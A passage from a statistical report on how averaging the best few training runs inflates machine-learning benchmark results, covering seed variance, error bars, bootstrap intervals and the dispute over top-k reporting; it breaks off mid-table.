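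Estimating the split requires several seeds per configuration. The invented sweep from the start of this report has four configurations with three seeds each. The variance between seeds, averaged over the configurations, is 44, so σ_e is 6.6 points. The variance of the four configuration means is 51.3. Each mean averages three seeds, so seed noise contributes a third of 44, or 14.7. Subtracting that leaves 36.7, so σ_c is 6.1 points. For the top 3 of 12 runs, i is 1.18, and the formula predicts an excess of 10.6 points, of which 4.8 would remain after retraining. The actual top-3 average was 10.3 points above the sweep's mean. One of the selected runs came from configuration B and two from C. The means of those configurations, counting C twice, average 74.0, which is 5.0 points above the sweep's mean.

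Without distribution shift, seed luck can be negligible. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) retrained eight configurations of a standard image classifier 128 times each. The configurations ranged from very good to the worst in the sweep, and for the better ones the standard deviation between seeds was only 0.12 percentage points. If the standard deviation between configurations were 3 points, more than 99% of the excess would remain after retraining with new seeds. Under distribution shift, luck can account for most of the excess. The standard deviation between seeds at the fifth hospital was six to eight points, and with a value of 7 and the same variation between configurations, only about 16% of the excess would remain.

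"Luck" here means luck in training. A lucky network really is better on the test domain, and a user who deploys that exact network keeps the benefit. Most readers of a benchmark will train the method again, though, and lose that benefit.

### Noisy measurements increase the bias

A finite test set also adds luck to a run's score, and this luck doesn't carry over to a new test set even if the model stays the same. Bouthillier and colleagues model it with the binomial distribution, so the score of a classifier with true accuracy p on N independent examples has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N). On three classification tasks, this model matched the variation they saw when they resampled the data. For an accuracy of 70% on 500 images, the formula gives about 2 percentage points.

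Adding independent measurement noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to the variation above (standard deviations of 3 and 2) raises the expected excess from 5.3 points to 6.1. But the part that comes from good configurations falls from 3.7 points to 3.2, because the noise leads to worse configurations being selected.

This calculation overstates the problem when every run is scored on the same test images, because images that are hard for all models lower every score together without changing the ranking. It understates the problem when examples come in clusters, such as thousands of tissue squares cut from ten slides. Mistakes on squares from the same slide tend to be correlated, so the effective test set is much smaller than the number of squares.

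Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) write in *Let's Play Again* that the bias grows when there are more models to choose from, when test episodes are fewer or shorter, and when inherent variability is greater. The number of models enters the formula through i, and the other two factors enter through s. They add that when models differ in variability, picking the maximum often selects the most variable model instead of the one with the highest expected score.

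Their experiments show how large this variability can be. They trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had every trained model play 100 games. One set of Breakout models averaged 209.3 points, with a standard error of 3.2. If that standard error covers all 1,000 games, single-game scores had a standard deviation of about 100. If ten equally good models each played ten games, the best average would exceed the true mean by about 49 points, or nearly a quarter. With 100 games each, the excess would be about 16 points.

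Such differences have affected published comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that the algorithm DER scored far above the published results of CURL, a supposed improvement on it, when they evaluated DER with CURL's maximum-based protocol.

### Ranking by an imperfect score

So far the selection score has been the test score itself. Now suppose the researcher ranks runs by a different measurement, such as training-domain validation, whose correlation with test accuracy is r. The selected runs lie i standard deviations above the mean on the selection score. If the two scores are jointly normal, a run that is one standard deviation better on the selection score is on average r standard deviations better on the test. The expected test average of the selected runs is therefore

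$$m + r \cdot s \cdot i.$$

With s = 3.6 and the top 3 of 20 runs, a correlation of 0.5 gives an expected gain of 2.6 points over the mean, and a correlation of 0.2 gives 1.1. With a correlation of zero, selection does no better on average than picking runs at random, and with a negative correlation it does worse.

Selection doesn't inflate the test average in this case, as long as the test examples weren't used for ranking. The same networks should score about as well on new data from the test domain. Selection instead inflates the score used for ranking, so a validation accuracy used to rank the runs shouldn't also be the reported result.

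Some of the gain may still disappear on retraining. The whole 2.6 points should remain if the two scores agree because good settings improve both, but none of it will if they agree because some seeds happen to produce networks that are better everywhere. In the same example, oracle selection shows a gain of 5.3 points, of which 3.7 would remain after retraining. It therefore finds better configurations than the honest procedure but overstates how good they are.

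An imperfect score also changes the comparison between the two methods with equal means. If r is 0.3 for both, their reported averages are 70.9% and 72.6%, and the lead shrinks from 5.9 points to 1.8. If r is 0.3 for the steady method and 0.1 for the variable one, the lead disappears, because the variable method's good runs are harder to recognise and this cancels out its larger spread (0.3 × 2 = 0.1 × 6).

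### Overfitting the selection score

Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that a longer search can do harm, whereas the formula r·s·i predicts that it always helps at least a little if r is positive and constant. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples from a known source and tuned a classifier on each to minimise its cross-validation error, which is measured by repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. On average, the cross-validation error kept falling throughout the search. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because the search had started fitting random quirks of the particular sample.

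This can happen because r isn't constant. The selection score may separate good settings from bad ones very well across a whole sweep but be almost useless for ranking the best few. An optimiser that keeps improving the selection score mostly evaluates settings in that top group.

A search over more hyperparameters has more chances to select a setting that scored well by luck. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of the same classifier on 13 benchmark datasets, one with a single scale setting for all input features and one with a separate scale for each. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse, but it was significantly better on only one dataset and significantly worse on most. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training examples and 13 features, its test error was 22.8% against 16.7% for the simple version, even though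 it had the better selection score. A robustness method with several penalty weights faces the same risk when the validation set is small.

They also measured the bias from using the same data for selection and testing. A common shortcut was to tune once on all the data and then estimate the error by cross-validation with those settings. Even with only two hyperparameters to tune, the shortcut made the error look lower on all 13 datasets than tuning afresh inside every split did, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. The largest bias was on a breast-cancer dataset where three classifiers, when evaluated fairly, differed by only about 0.2 points.

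Bias can change the ranking of methods if it affects some more than others. Cawley and Talbot tested for this with another popular shortcut, which tunes on the first five versions of a dataset and uses the median settings for every version. On the heart-disease data, the shortcut overstated one classifier's performance by 1.01 points and another's by 0.27. Across the 13 datasets, this difference in bias was statistically significant on five, and it favoured the same classifier each time. The shortcut also favoured the noisiest selection procedures most, because taking a median hid the harm that noise did to individual searches.

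These experiments used small datasets, older classifiers and test data that resembled the training data, so the sizes of the biases won't transfer directly to deep networks under distribution shift. The same mechanism should still apply, because it requires only a noisy selection score and a search that optimises it.

### Where the normal model fails

Accuracy has a ceiling, so real sweeps can't have the long upper tail of a normal distribution. Lourie and colleagues (2025) trained 1,024 configurations on each of three tasks. They found that near the best possible score, ignoring seed noise, the share of configurations within a distance d of that score is proportional to d^(γ/2), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. With normal seed noise added, this distribution fitted the best 34% to 57% of runs, depending on the task.

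With γ = 2, scores are spread evenly up to the ceiling, and with γ = 1 they cluster just below it. The table applies each shape to the whole sweep, which is a simplification, and gives the excess in standard deviations, as before.

| Shape of the scores | Best of 20 | Top 3 of 20 | Top 3 of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.87 | 1.47 | 2.8 |
| Even up to a ceiling (γ = 2) | 1.57 | 1.40 | 1.72 |
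| Piled up below a ceiling (γ = 1) | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.12 |

For the top 3 of 20 runs, the normal formula is nearly right if scores are spread evenly, but it overestimates the gain over a typical run by about 40% if they cluster near the method's upper limit. It is much less reliable for large sweeps, where the predicted gain keeps growing long after a real method has reached that limit.

Training failures can cause larger errors. Suppose a fifth of a method's runs collapse to 50% and the rest reach 75%. The mean is 70% and the standard deviation is 10 points, so the formula predicts an average of 84.7% for the top 3 of 20 runs. The true figure is 75%, the highest score any run can reach. Rare successes can make the prediction too low. If a tenth of runs reach 88% and the rest 68%, the mean is again 70% and the standard deviation is 6 points. The formula predicts 78.8% for the top 3 of 20,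 slightly below the true expectation of 80.1%. Clary and colleagues found two-peaked score distributions in their Atari experiments, including a set of models whose mean was among the least common scores. A histogram of the sweep would reveal such cases.

The split between configuration and seed also assumes that scores vary with the seed by the same amount in every configuration. In the retraining experiment by Lourie, He and Cho, the worst configurations had more variable scores, and the scores of the very worst were not normally distributed. This matters little if unstable configurations stay near the bottom, but in the invented sweep the top run was a lucky seed of the erratic configuration B. When unstable configurations can reach the top, luck accounts for a larger share of the excess than the formula gives.

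Finally, the runs may not be independent. Twenty runs made from four configurations with five seeds each contain only four draws of the configuration effect. The best of four configurations lies on average 1.03 configuration standard deviations above the mean, however many seeds each one gets, compared with 1.87 for the best of twenty. Searches that use earlier results to choose later settings also break the assumption, because their later runs tend to be better than their early ones. Their m and s depend on the optimiser's path as well as on the method, so the formula is at best a rough guide.

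## What does the standard deviation beside a top-k average measure?

The "±" beside a top-k average usually gives the standard deviation of the k selected runs, which measures how much those runs differ from each other. Readers are more likely to want to know how much another training run would differ, or how much the average would change if another team repeated the whole sweep. The "±" can stand for any of these three quantities, which differ in size.

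### One symbol, four quantities

Suppose a method's runs average 70% with a standard deviation of 4 points. Hyperparameter settings contribute a standard deviation of 3.2 points and seeds contribute 2.4 (3.2² + 2.4² = 4²). A researcher makes 20 runs, ranks them by test score and reports the average of the top 3, which is about 75.9% by the formula in the last section. The standard deviation reported beside that average could be any of four different numbers.

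| Quantity | Question it answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over seeds of one configuration | How much do repeated trainings with the same settings differ? | 2.4 |
| Spread among the three kept runs | How similar are the models that the researcher kept? | 1.8 |
| Usual standard error, 1.8/√3 | How precise would the average be if these were three ordinary, unselected runs? | 1.0 |
| Spread of the top-3 average over repeated sweeps | How much would the published number change if someone repeated everything? | 1.5 |

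Papers report different quantities after the ± sign. Henderson and colleagues print standard errors over five trials, so their return of 4,198 ± 606 for the algorithm DDPG on the simulated running robot corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1,355 between trials. Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues, in *BiasBed* (2023), print standard deviations over ten runs. Other papers quote only the error from having a finite number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model, changing only the seed, and found that the variation between trainings was roughly twice that error.

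### Why the kept runs look consistent

Keeping the best runs cuts off the rest of the distribution, and what remains is narrow. For normal scores, let p be the share of runs kept and a the cut-off, in standard deviations above the mean, that leaves a share p above it. The kept runs then have mean λ = φ(a)/p and variance

$$v = 1 + a\lambda - \lambda^2,$$

where φ is the normal density as before. The top 3 of 20 are the top 15%, which gives a = 1.04, λ = 1.55 and v = 0.195. The square root of 0.195 is 0.44, so the kept runs have less than half the standard deviation of the full sweep.

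The standard deviation shrinks further as the sweep grows, to about 0.30 for the top 3 of 500 runs. A researcher who runs a larger sweep therefore reports a higher average and a smaller ±, even though the method itself is no more stable.

The trimming is this strong only when the reported score is also the selection score. If the two have correlation r, the kept runs' standard deviation on the reported score is √(1 − r²(1 − v)) times that of the full sweep, or 0.89 times for r = 0.5. This may partly explain why the spreads in Li and colleagues' table of noisy digits often widen beyond D4, the noise level used for ranking. For ERM on the larger network, they are 0.3 points at D4, 5.5 at D5 and 14.6 at D6. The steep fall in accuracy over those noise levels also widens the spread.

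### What a second sweep would give

Agarwal and colleagues point out that if a researcher runs an algorithm N times and takes the best result, the N runs together are one run of a new algorithm, "best of N". The same holds for a top-3 average, so a sweep of 20 runs yields only one observation of it.

The variation between sweeps can still be calculated if the scores are normally distributed. *On a Notion of Outliers Based on Ratios of Order Statistics* (2022) explains that once the score of the best rejected run is known, the k kept runs behave like independent draws from the part of the distribution above it. The top-k average therefore varies between sweeps because both this cut-off score and the draws above it change.

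The draws contribute a variance of v/k, in units of s². For the cut-off, the standard large-sample result is a variance of p(1 − p)/(nφ(a)²). Raising the cut-off by a small amount raises the mean above it by λ(λ − a) times that amount. Squaring this factor, multiplying, and using k = np gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(T_k) \approx \frac{s^2}{k}\left[\,v + (1-p)(\lambda - a)^2\right].$$

For the top 15%, the bracket is 0.195 + 0.228 = 0.423. Dividing by three and taking the square root gives 0.38 standard deviations. The actual distribution of the cut-off in a sweep of 20 gives about 0.37, so the approximation is good even here. The usual standard error includes only the first term and comes to 0.25.

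The true variation is thus about one and a half times the usual standard error. This ratio hardly depends on how selective the researcher was. It is 1.37 when the researcher keeps half the runs and 1.47 when they keep the top 3 of 500. With k = 3, the printed standard deviation (0.44) happens to be closer to the true variation (0.38) than the usual standard error is.

Li and colleagues report 94.1 ± 1.0 for CAD and 93.2 ± 0.4 for Mixup at D4 with the small network. The usual standard error of the difference is 0.6 points. Multiplying it by 1.5 as a rough correction gives 0.9, which is as large as CAD's lead. Even the corrected figure is unreliable, because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. With three independent normal scores, the estimate falls between 0.16 and 1.9 times the true value in 95% of cases.

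*Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) shows how much real sweeps can differ. It compares two text classifiers, a simple network and an LSTM (a network that reads text in order), by the best score each had reached after each round of random search. In one sample of 25 rounds, the LSTM overtook the simple network after 13 or 20 rounds, depending on the estimator, but in another sample of 25 it never did.

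### Why a t-test on the kept runs fails

A t-test divides the gap between two averages by a standard error computed from the spread within each group. It assumes independent draws from the two methods, but the top three runs of a sweep are neither independent nor typical.

One consequence is too many false positives. If two identical methods each report the average of their top 3 of 20 runs, the gap between the averages varies about 1.4 times as much as the test assumes. If we treat the kept runs as roughly normal, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% would declare a difference about 12% of the time.

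The larger problem is that the test compares the best runs, while readers usually want to know about ordinary ones. The two methods from the last section both average 70%, with standard deviations of 2 and 6 points, and their typical top-3 results are 72.9 ± 0.9 and 78.8 ± 2.6. Student's t-test on these results gives p ≈ 0.02, although a randomly chosen run of either method does equally well on average. The best runs do differ, but a small p-value can't show whether good settings or lucky seeds are responsible.

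A test can also give misleading results when the runs were not selected, as Henderson and colleagues showed by splitting up ten runs with identical settings. Their test counted successive scores from one run as separate evidence. A t-test on a top-k average similarly counts the k best runs of one sweep as k separate trials.

### When the ± is very large

Selection should make the spread small, so a large one needs an explanation. The clearest case in Li and colleagues' table is CAD's 78.8 ± 19.6 with the larger network. If the scores were normally distributed, a spread of 19.6 among the top 15% would imply a standard deviation of about 44 points for the whole sweep. That is close to the maximum possible for accuracies between 10% and 100%, and would require about half the runs to be near each extreme. A poor run among the three, as suggested earlier, is a much more likely explanation.

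This pattern arises easily when success is rare. In the earlier example, a tenth of a method's runs reach 88% and the rest reach 68%. The next table gives the possible top-3 results from 20 runs.

| Successful runs in the sweep | Probability | Top-3 result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 68.0 ± 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 74.7 ± 11.5 |
| 2 | 29% | 81.3 ± 11.5 |
| 3 or more | 32% | 88.0 ± 0 |

Over repeated sweeps, the top-k average has a standard deviation of 6.8 points, but the standard deviation printed beside it is always far above or far below that. A result of 88.0 ± 0 looks reliable but comes from a method that fails nine times in ten, and ± 11.5 appears beside two very different averages. A large ± indicates that the top k contains a failure, but a small one doesn't mean that most runs succeed.

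### How much do identical runs differ under shift?

The spread over seeds tends to be much larger on shifted data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet with identical settings. After removing the noise due to a finite test set, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary validation photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects. The cause is unknown. With a standard deviation of 0.257 points, the best and worst of 50 runs will differ by more than a point on average.

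*BiasBed*, which tests methods meant to stop image classifiers relying on texture, reports wider spreads. Over ten runs, ERM scored 73.8 ± 0.2 on ImageNet, 47.3 ± 2.4 on silhouettes and 22.6 ± 3.3 on edge drawings. One of the specialised methods scored 34.7 ± 7.4 on edge drawings. Part of the extra spread may be test-set noise, which the 1,000-network study removed.

Accuracy on shifted data also swings between checkpoints of the same run, even when their validation scores are similar. Kalischek and colleagues compared the checkpoint from each run that did best on the test data with the one chosen using validation data. Their results on edge drawings are averages over ten runs.

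| Method | Best checkpoint on the test data | Checkpoint picked by validation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.6 | 22.6 |
| SagNet | 32.7 | 25.3 |
| pAdaIN | 29.0 | 22.3 |
| InfoDrop | 31.7 | 19.0 |

The choice of checkpoint changes ERM's score by ten points, three times its standard deviation between runs. It also changes the ranking, with InfoDrop leading pAdaIN by 2.7 points in one column and trailing it by 3.3 in the other. If every run uses the same checkpoint rule, the standard deviation of the final scores doesn't include this variation.

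Kalischek and colleagues found that no method significantly beat ERM across the datasets with a true shift. Their test ranks the methods within each dataset and checks whether the ranks are consistent across datasets, so it measures variation between datasets. ERM trained on images with altered textures scored 58.4 ± 3.1 on edge drawings, 36 points above plain ERM, a gap too large for seed noise to explain. The test still found no overall difference between the two, partly because training on altered textures lowered the score on ordinary photographs by 18 points.

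The most extreme seed effect comes from certified robustness, where a verifier tries to prove, image by image, that no small change to the pixels can alter the network's answer. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on handwritten digits with different seeds. Accuracy varied by only 0.057 points, but the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Testing only 100 images would account for about 5 points of that standard deviation. The spread was also largest at an intermediate size of pixel change, where the average share was falling fastest.

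Le and Cao list 11 papers that claim improvements of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness without confidence intervals. Their experiments on small networks show that a single run per method is poor evidence, though not that any particular improvement is spurious. They also split the 100 test images in half to check whether seeds that scored well on one half also scored well on the other. The correlation between halves was at least 0.97 on digits but fell as low as 0.31 on images of Martian frost, so some of the apparent difference between seeds there came from the choice of test images.

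Seed variation can be small compared with the differences between datasets. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026), a comparison of models for images from swallowed camera capsules, measured macro F1 (an accuracy-like score that weights all classes equally) over three seeds. The standard deviations were between 0.006 and 0.012, while one model averaged 0.312 on one target dataset and 0.190 on another. This check covered only two model families. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), variation grew with the size of the shift, but averaging over three datasets cut the largest standard deviation for one method from 0.10 to 0.05, roughly the reduction expected from averaging three independent results.

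In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data such as video with sound. One dataset shows actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, and models are trained on two of these groups and tested on the third. Over three seeds of each chosen configuration, the leading method scored 70.95 ± 1.26 and ERM scored 68.93 ± 1.59. With these spreads, the 2.0-point lead has a standard error of 1.2, so variation between seeds alone could plausibly account for it.

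The choice of seed can also reverse a conclusion in studies that don't involve distribution shift. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many problems a language model forgets for each one it learns when training on its own answers. For one method this ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across seeds, so a single seed could suggest either a net gain or a net loss in problems solved.

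### Extra seeds do not repeat the search

Retraining one configuration with more seeds doesn't show how much results vary when the search is repeated and finds a different configuration. Bouthillier and colleagues measured this variation on five tasks without distribution shift. They varied each source of randomness in training 200 times while holding the others fixed, and repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times, with up to 200 trials in each search. Resampling the data caused the most variation. Repeating the search caused about as much variation as changing the initial weights. Many papers vary the initial weights but run the search only once.

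If all k results use the configuration from one search, they share its luck. Let V be the variance of one result and ρ the average correlation between results. The variance of their average is then

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V.$$

Only the first term vanishes as k grows. With ρ = 0.5, three seeds leave a variance of 0.67V and a hundred seeds leave 0.505V, so averaging a hundred retrainings reduces the variance about as much as averaging two complete repetitions of the search. This matches the best result Bouthillier and colleagues got by varying only the initial weights. When they also varied the data split and the other random parts of training, 100 retrainings were equivalent to between 2 and 100 repetitions, depending on the task. Producing 100 results this way took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when repeating the search each time.

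### How many runs does an interval need?

Bootstrap intervals estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing from the observed runs with replacement. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of experiments, and its coverage is the share of experiments in which it does. Agarwal and colleagues checked coverage with 200 runs of one algorithm on 26 Atari games. Intervals for the average score on a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs to come close to 95% coverage, and on many games they fell short even with 30. Intervals for a summary over all 26 games needed only 5 to 10 runs per game, though they were too narrow with three.

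By this standard, the intervals that Henderson and colleagues computed for single tasks from five trials are probably also too narrow. The intervals for the running robot are already wide, at 3,664 to 6,574 for DDPG and 2,288 to 5,131 for a rival algorithm, ACKTR.

### Resampling the whole sweep

A better interval for a top-k average repeats the selection inside the bootstrap. To compare methods A and B:

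1. List every run of each method with its selection score and its test score.
2. Draw n runs with replacement from A's list, keeping each run's two scores together, and do the same for B.
3. Rank the drawn runs of each method by selection score, keep the top k and average their test scores.
4. Record A's average minus B's.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times, and report the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded differences.

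If several runs share a configuration, the researcher should draw whole configurations with all their seeds, because those runs aren't independent.

The interval should be for the difference between the two averages, because requiring their separate intervals not to overlap is too strict a test. When runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of the top 3 of 20 runs has a 95% interval of about ±2.9 points, so two such intervals overlap until the gap reaches 5.8 points. The interval for the difference is only ±4.1 points. A three-point lead between two sweeps of this size would still be weak evidence that the same method would win again.

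Twenty runs are few for this bootstrap, because the result depends on the extreme runs, of which the sweep has only a handful. No resample can contain a score above the best run observed. When runs are ranked by test score, the best run appears at least three times in 7.5% of resamples and fills the whole top 3. A 95% interval excludes only the highest 2.5% of resampled averages, so its upper end for one method's top-3 average is always exactly the score of that method's best run. The resampled averages are also too low, by 0.09 standard deviations on average for normal scores. This bias cancels in the difference between two methods if their scores vary equally, but with standard deviations of 2 and 6 points it shifts the difference by about 0.4 points against the more variable method.

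Lourie and colleagues tested the bootstrap for the best score of a search, which raises the same difficulty. With 50 rounds of search, the coverage of nominal 95% intervals was close to target for small budgets but fell sharply as the budget approached 50. Averaging the top 3 of all 20 runs is similar because the budget equals the number of runs available, so the bootstrap interval for that average is best treated as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

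They instead put a confidence band around the whole distribution of scores and convert it into a band for the best score at each budget. For the median best score, this band has exactly the stated coverage for any continuous score distribution, provided that the search draws its configurations independently. But at 80% confidence, an informative upper limit for the best of j runs requires about 6.25j runs, so a sweep of 20 is enough for the best of three, while the best of 20 would require about 125.

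## When is averaging the best few runs defensible?

Averaging the best few runs is easiest to defend when an occasional run fails completely. If nine runs of a method score 90% and one scores 10%, the mean is 82%, a score that none of the runs had, while the top-3 average is 90%. Defenders add that an average of several runs is less extreme than the single best run, and that practitioners also train several models and keep the best. Averaging the best runs may also suit a study of how well a method can perform rather than how well it usually performs.

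A single crash in ten runs justifies dropping only the worst run, which is enough to remove the crash. If no run crashes and the scores are normally distributed, keeping the best nine raises the average by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 for keeping the best three.

Whether it is fair to repeat a crashed run also depends on why it crashed. If a graphics card fails, the researcher can repeat the run without biasing the result, as long as the decision to repeat it doesn't depend on the score. If training itself went wrong, other people who use the method may have the same problem, so the failure is part of the method's performance.

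### A defence based on failed runs

Kumar and Nagaraj (2024) explicitly defend top-k averages in *Introspective Experience Replay*. In experience replay, a reinforcement learning program stores its past experience and keeps training on samples of it. Their method samples the moments leading up to surprising events. They compared it with three other sampling methods on 13 tasks, from balancing a pole to Atari games, and reported the best three of five runs.

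Kumar and Nagaraj argue that reinforcement learning runs often either work or fail badly, so a bad run is better modelled as a fault than as normal noise around a mean. With few runs, the mean depends heavily on how many happened to fail. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) criticises papers that average their best-performing runs and recommends using more seeds. Kumar and Nagaraj reply that running more than 20 seeds would take a lot of compute. They also reject reporting the single best run, because it greatly overestimates performance.

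Kumar and Nagaraj support the argument with a simulation of three algorithms in 20 environments. In every environment, each algorithm scores 0 in half of its runs. In the other half, A scores 0.9, B scores 1.0 and C scores 0.8. They drew ten runs per algorithm and environment in each of 500 trials and checked how often each summary identified B as the best algorithm. The top-k average did so more often than the mean.

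B's top-3 average is 1.0 if at least three of its ten runs succeed, and neither rival can score that high. Ranking by the top-3 average therefore puts B first in about 95% of environments. Ranking by the mean puts B first in only about 48%, because a single extra success for A usually outweighs B's slightly higher score. Each algorithm would need about 490 runs for the mean to rank B above A 95% of the time in one environment.

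The top-3 average does well in this simulation because we assume that all three algorithms have the same failure rate. Any difference in their number of failures is therefore due to chance, and discarding the failed runs removes this noise while keeping the real difference between the algorithms. *Position* (2024) argues that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds per environment, and that there are no shortcuts. The top-3 average is a shortcut here only because of the assumed equal failure rates.

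The simulation also favors top-k averages more than the experiments it is meant to justify, which kept three of five runs. With five runs, the top-3 average picks B in 58% of environments and the mean picks it in 47%. Kumar and Nagaraj report that adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every score made little difference. A normal approximation suggests a larger effect, with the top 3 of 10 picking B only about two-thirds of the time, though still more often than the mean.

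Comparing the algorithms one environment at a time also puts the mean at a disadvantage. B is the best algorithm in all 20 environments, so a researcher could instead compare the algorithms by their means over all 200 runs each, and would pick B about 85% of the time.

### Methods that fail at different rates

The defence doesn't hold if one method fails more often than another. Suppose a reliable method always scores 0.95, while an erratic one scores 1.0 in 30% of runs and 0 in the rest. Their means are 0.95 and 0.30, but the erratic method has the higher top-3 average whenever at least three of its runs succeed. With ten runs, this happens 62% of the time.

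A larger sweep makes this mistake more likely. The erratic method wins 16% of the time with five runs and 96% of the time with twenty. If the researcher compares means over ten runs instead, the erratic method wins only when all ten succeed, which happens about six times in a million.

Failure rates may well have differed in Kumar and Nagaraj's own experiments. On the Atari racing game Enduro, their method scored 586 ± 111 and uniform replay, which samples past experience at random, scored 227 ± 319. If the ± is the standard deviation of the three kept runs, uniform replay probably had one run near 600 and two below 100. The two discarded runs can't have been better than the kept ones, so four of the five probably scored badly. Uniform replay's best run was probably about as good as a typical kept run of the new method, which suggests the methods differed mainly in reliability.

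The top-3 average reveals the problem on Enduro because it includes three of the five runs. But if each run has a 20% chance of succeeding, a sweep of 20 will contain at least three successes 79% of the time, and the top-3 average will then exclude every failed run.

Kumar and Nagaraj also describe a case of selection bias. They tuned prioritized replay, a rival method that samples experiences with large prediction errors more often, by trying five values for each of two settings. They then retrained the best combination on five tasks where tuning had seemed to help. It scored far below its grid-search result, even though the new score was an average of only the best three of five runs.

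They take this as evidence against reporting the single best result. This is reasonable because, for normally distributed scores, the best of 25 runs is expected to lie 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, while the average of the top 3 of 5 is expected to lie only 0.55 above it. But a top-k average can also be far above the mean. Kumar and Nagaraj cite the top 5 of 50 in Mnih and colleagues' Atari study as similar to their own choice, although its expected excess over the mean is about three times as large. Averaging the top three runs instead of reporting the best one halves the excess in a sweep of five, but helps far less in larger sweeps.

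### Training several models and keeping the best

Practitioners often train several models and keep the best one, so a benchmark could reasonably measure the result. But that result belongs to "best of N", which Agarwal and colleagues treat as a separate algorithm from the original algorithm A. They say it needs its own repeats, so getting ten results from the best of 10 takes 100 runs of A.

Whether A or its rival is better can depend on the number of runs, N. A user who can tell which run is best can expect a score of 1 − 0.7ᴺ from N runs of the erratic method.

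| Runs trained | Erratic method, expected best | Reliable method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The erratic method is the better choice on average for someone who can train and test at least nine models. Its expected top-3 average over ten runs is 0.81, but this doesn't estimate what a user with any particular budget would get. If scores are normally distributed, the expected average of the top 3 of 20 runs is about the same as the expected best of nine, so it understates what a user who trains 20 models and can identify the best one would get.

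A comparison is unfair if one method gets a best-of-N score and the other doesn't. The published results for SUNRISE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, used the best of eight configurations for each game, with three runs per configuration. Agarwal and colleagues gave its baseline, DER, the same advantage by adding a dummy hyperparameter, so that the eight "configurations" were identical. The advantage explained much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement over DER.

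The user must also have a way to find the best run. In reinforcement learning, they can simply let each trained agent play more games. Under distribution shift, finding the best run usually requires labelled data from the test domain. A user who can't tell the erratic method's good runs from its bad ones should expect 0.30, no matter how many models they train.

Users can detect some failures without test-domain labels, for example when a model also does badly on held-out data from the training domains. They can then discard the failed run and try again. If all of the erratic method's failures were of this kind, a user would need 3.3 runs on average to get a success. But the failures that make robustness benchmarks necessary often don't show up in the training domains, as Koh and colleagues found with the fifth hospital.

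### An older dispute about the best result

Researchers in evolutionary computation had this argument years earlier. Their algorithms search for good solutions by random variation and selection, so results vary between runs. Eiben and Jelasity (2002) proposed that studies report the best solution found, because that is what users want. Birattari and Dorigo (2007), in *How to assess and report the performance of a stochastic algorithm*, disputed the main argument for this. They accepted that a user may run an algorithm N times and keep the best result, but objected that other researchers cannot reproduce one lucky best result.

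Ivković, Jakobović and Golub (2016), in *Measuring performance of optimization algorithms in evolutionary computation*, suggest reporting quantiles, the scores that given shares of runs reach. If a share p of runs reaches a certain score, the probability that at least one of n independent runs reaches it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A score that a quarter of runs reach has a 68% chance of appearing at least once in four runs and a 94% chance in ten. Readers can repeat this calculation for the number of runs they can do. A larger sweep estimates the quantile more precisely but doesn't systematically raise it, whereas it does systematically raise a top-k average.

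*Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms* (2022) applies this idea to seven algorithms on 20 problems, with 101 runs of each. It reports the score reached by the best 10% of runs as peak performance, the median as average performance, and the score reached by 90% of runs as bad-case performance, so readers can see what a user might get with good or bad luck.

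Unlike image classifiers, these algorithms can calculate the quality of every solution they find, so the user can always pick the best of n runs. For a model under distribution shift, the formula gives the probability that the sweep contains a good model, but not the probability that the user will find it.

### What can a method reach?

A single good run can show that something is possible. Ivković and colleagues recommend reporting the best solution when it beats every known one, because it then provides valuable information about the problem, though not about the algorithm. Similarly, one network that accurately classifies the fifth hospital's slides shows that the available training data can produce such a network. One carefully tested run is enough to support that claim, so averaging three runs adds little.

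Comparing the best scores two methods can reach is much harder. The best run in a sweep shows only that the method can do at least that well. If one run in fifty reaches 95%, a sweep of 20 runs will miss that score about two times in three. A lower top-3 average therefore doesn't show that a method can't match its rival.

### Summaries that tolerate failed runs

A researcher can limit the influence of crashes without keeping only the best runs. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest 25% of scores and averages the rest. If scores are symmetric around their mean, this trimming adds no upward bias.

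The next table adds a third method, which scores 1.0 in 90% of runs and 0 in the other 10%. Except for the top-3 average, each value is the limit of that summary as the number of runs grows.

| Summary | Reliable | Occasional crash | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
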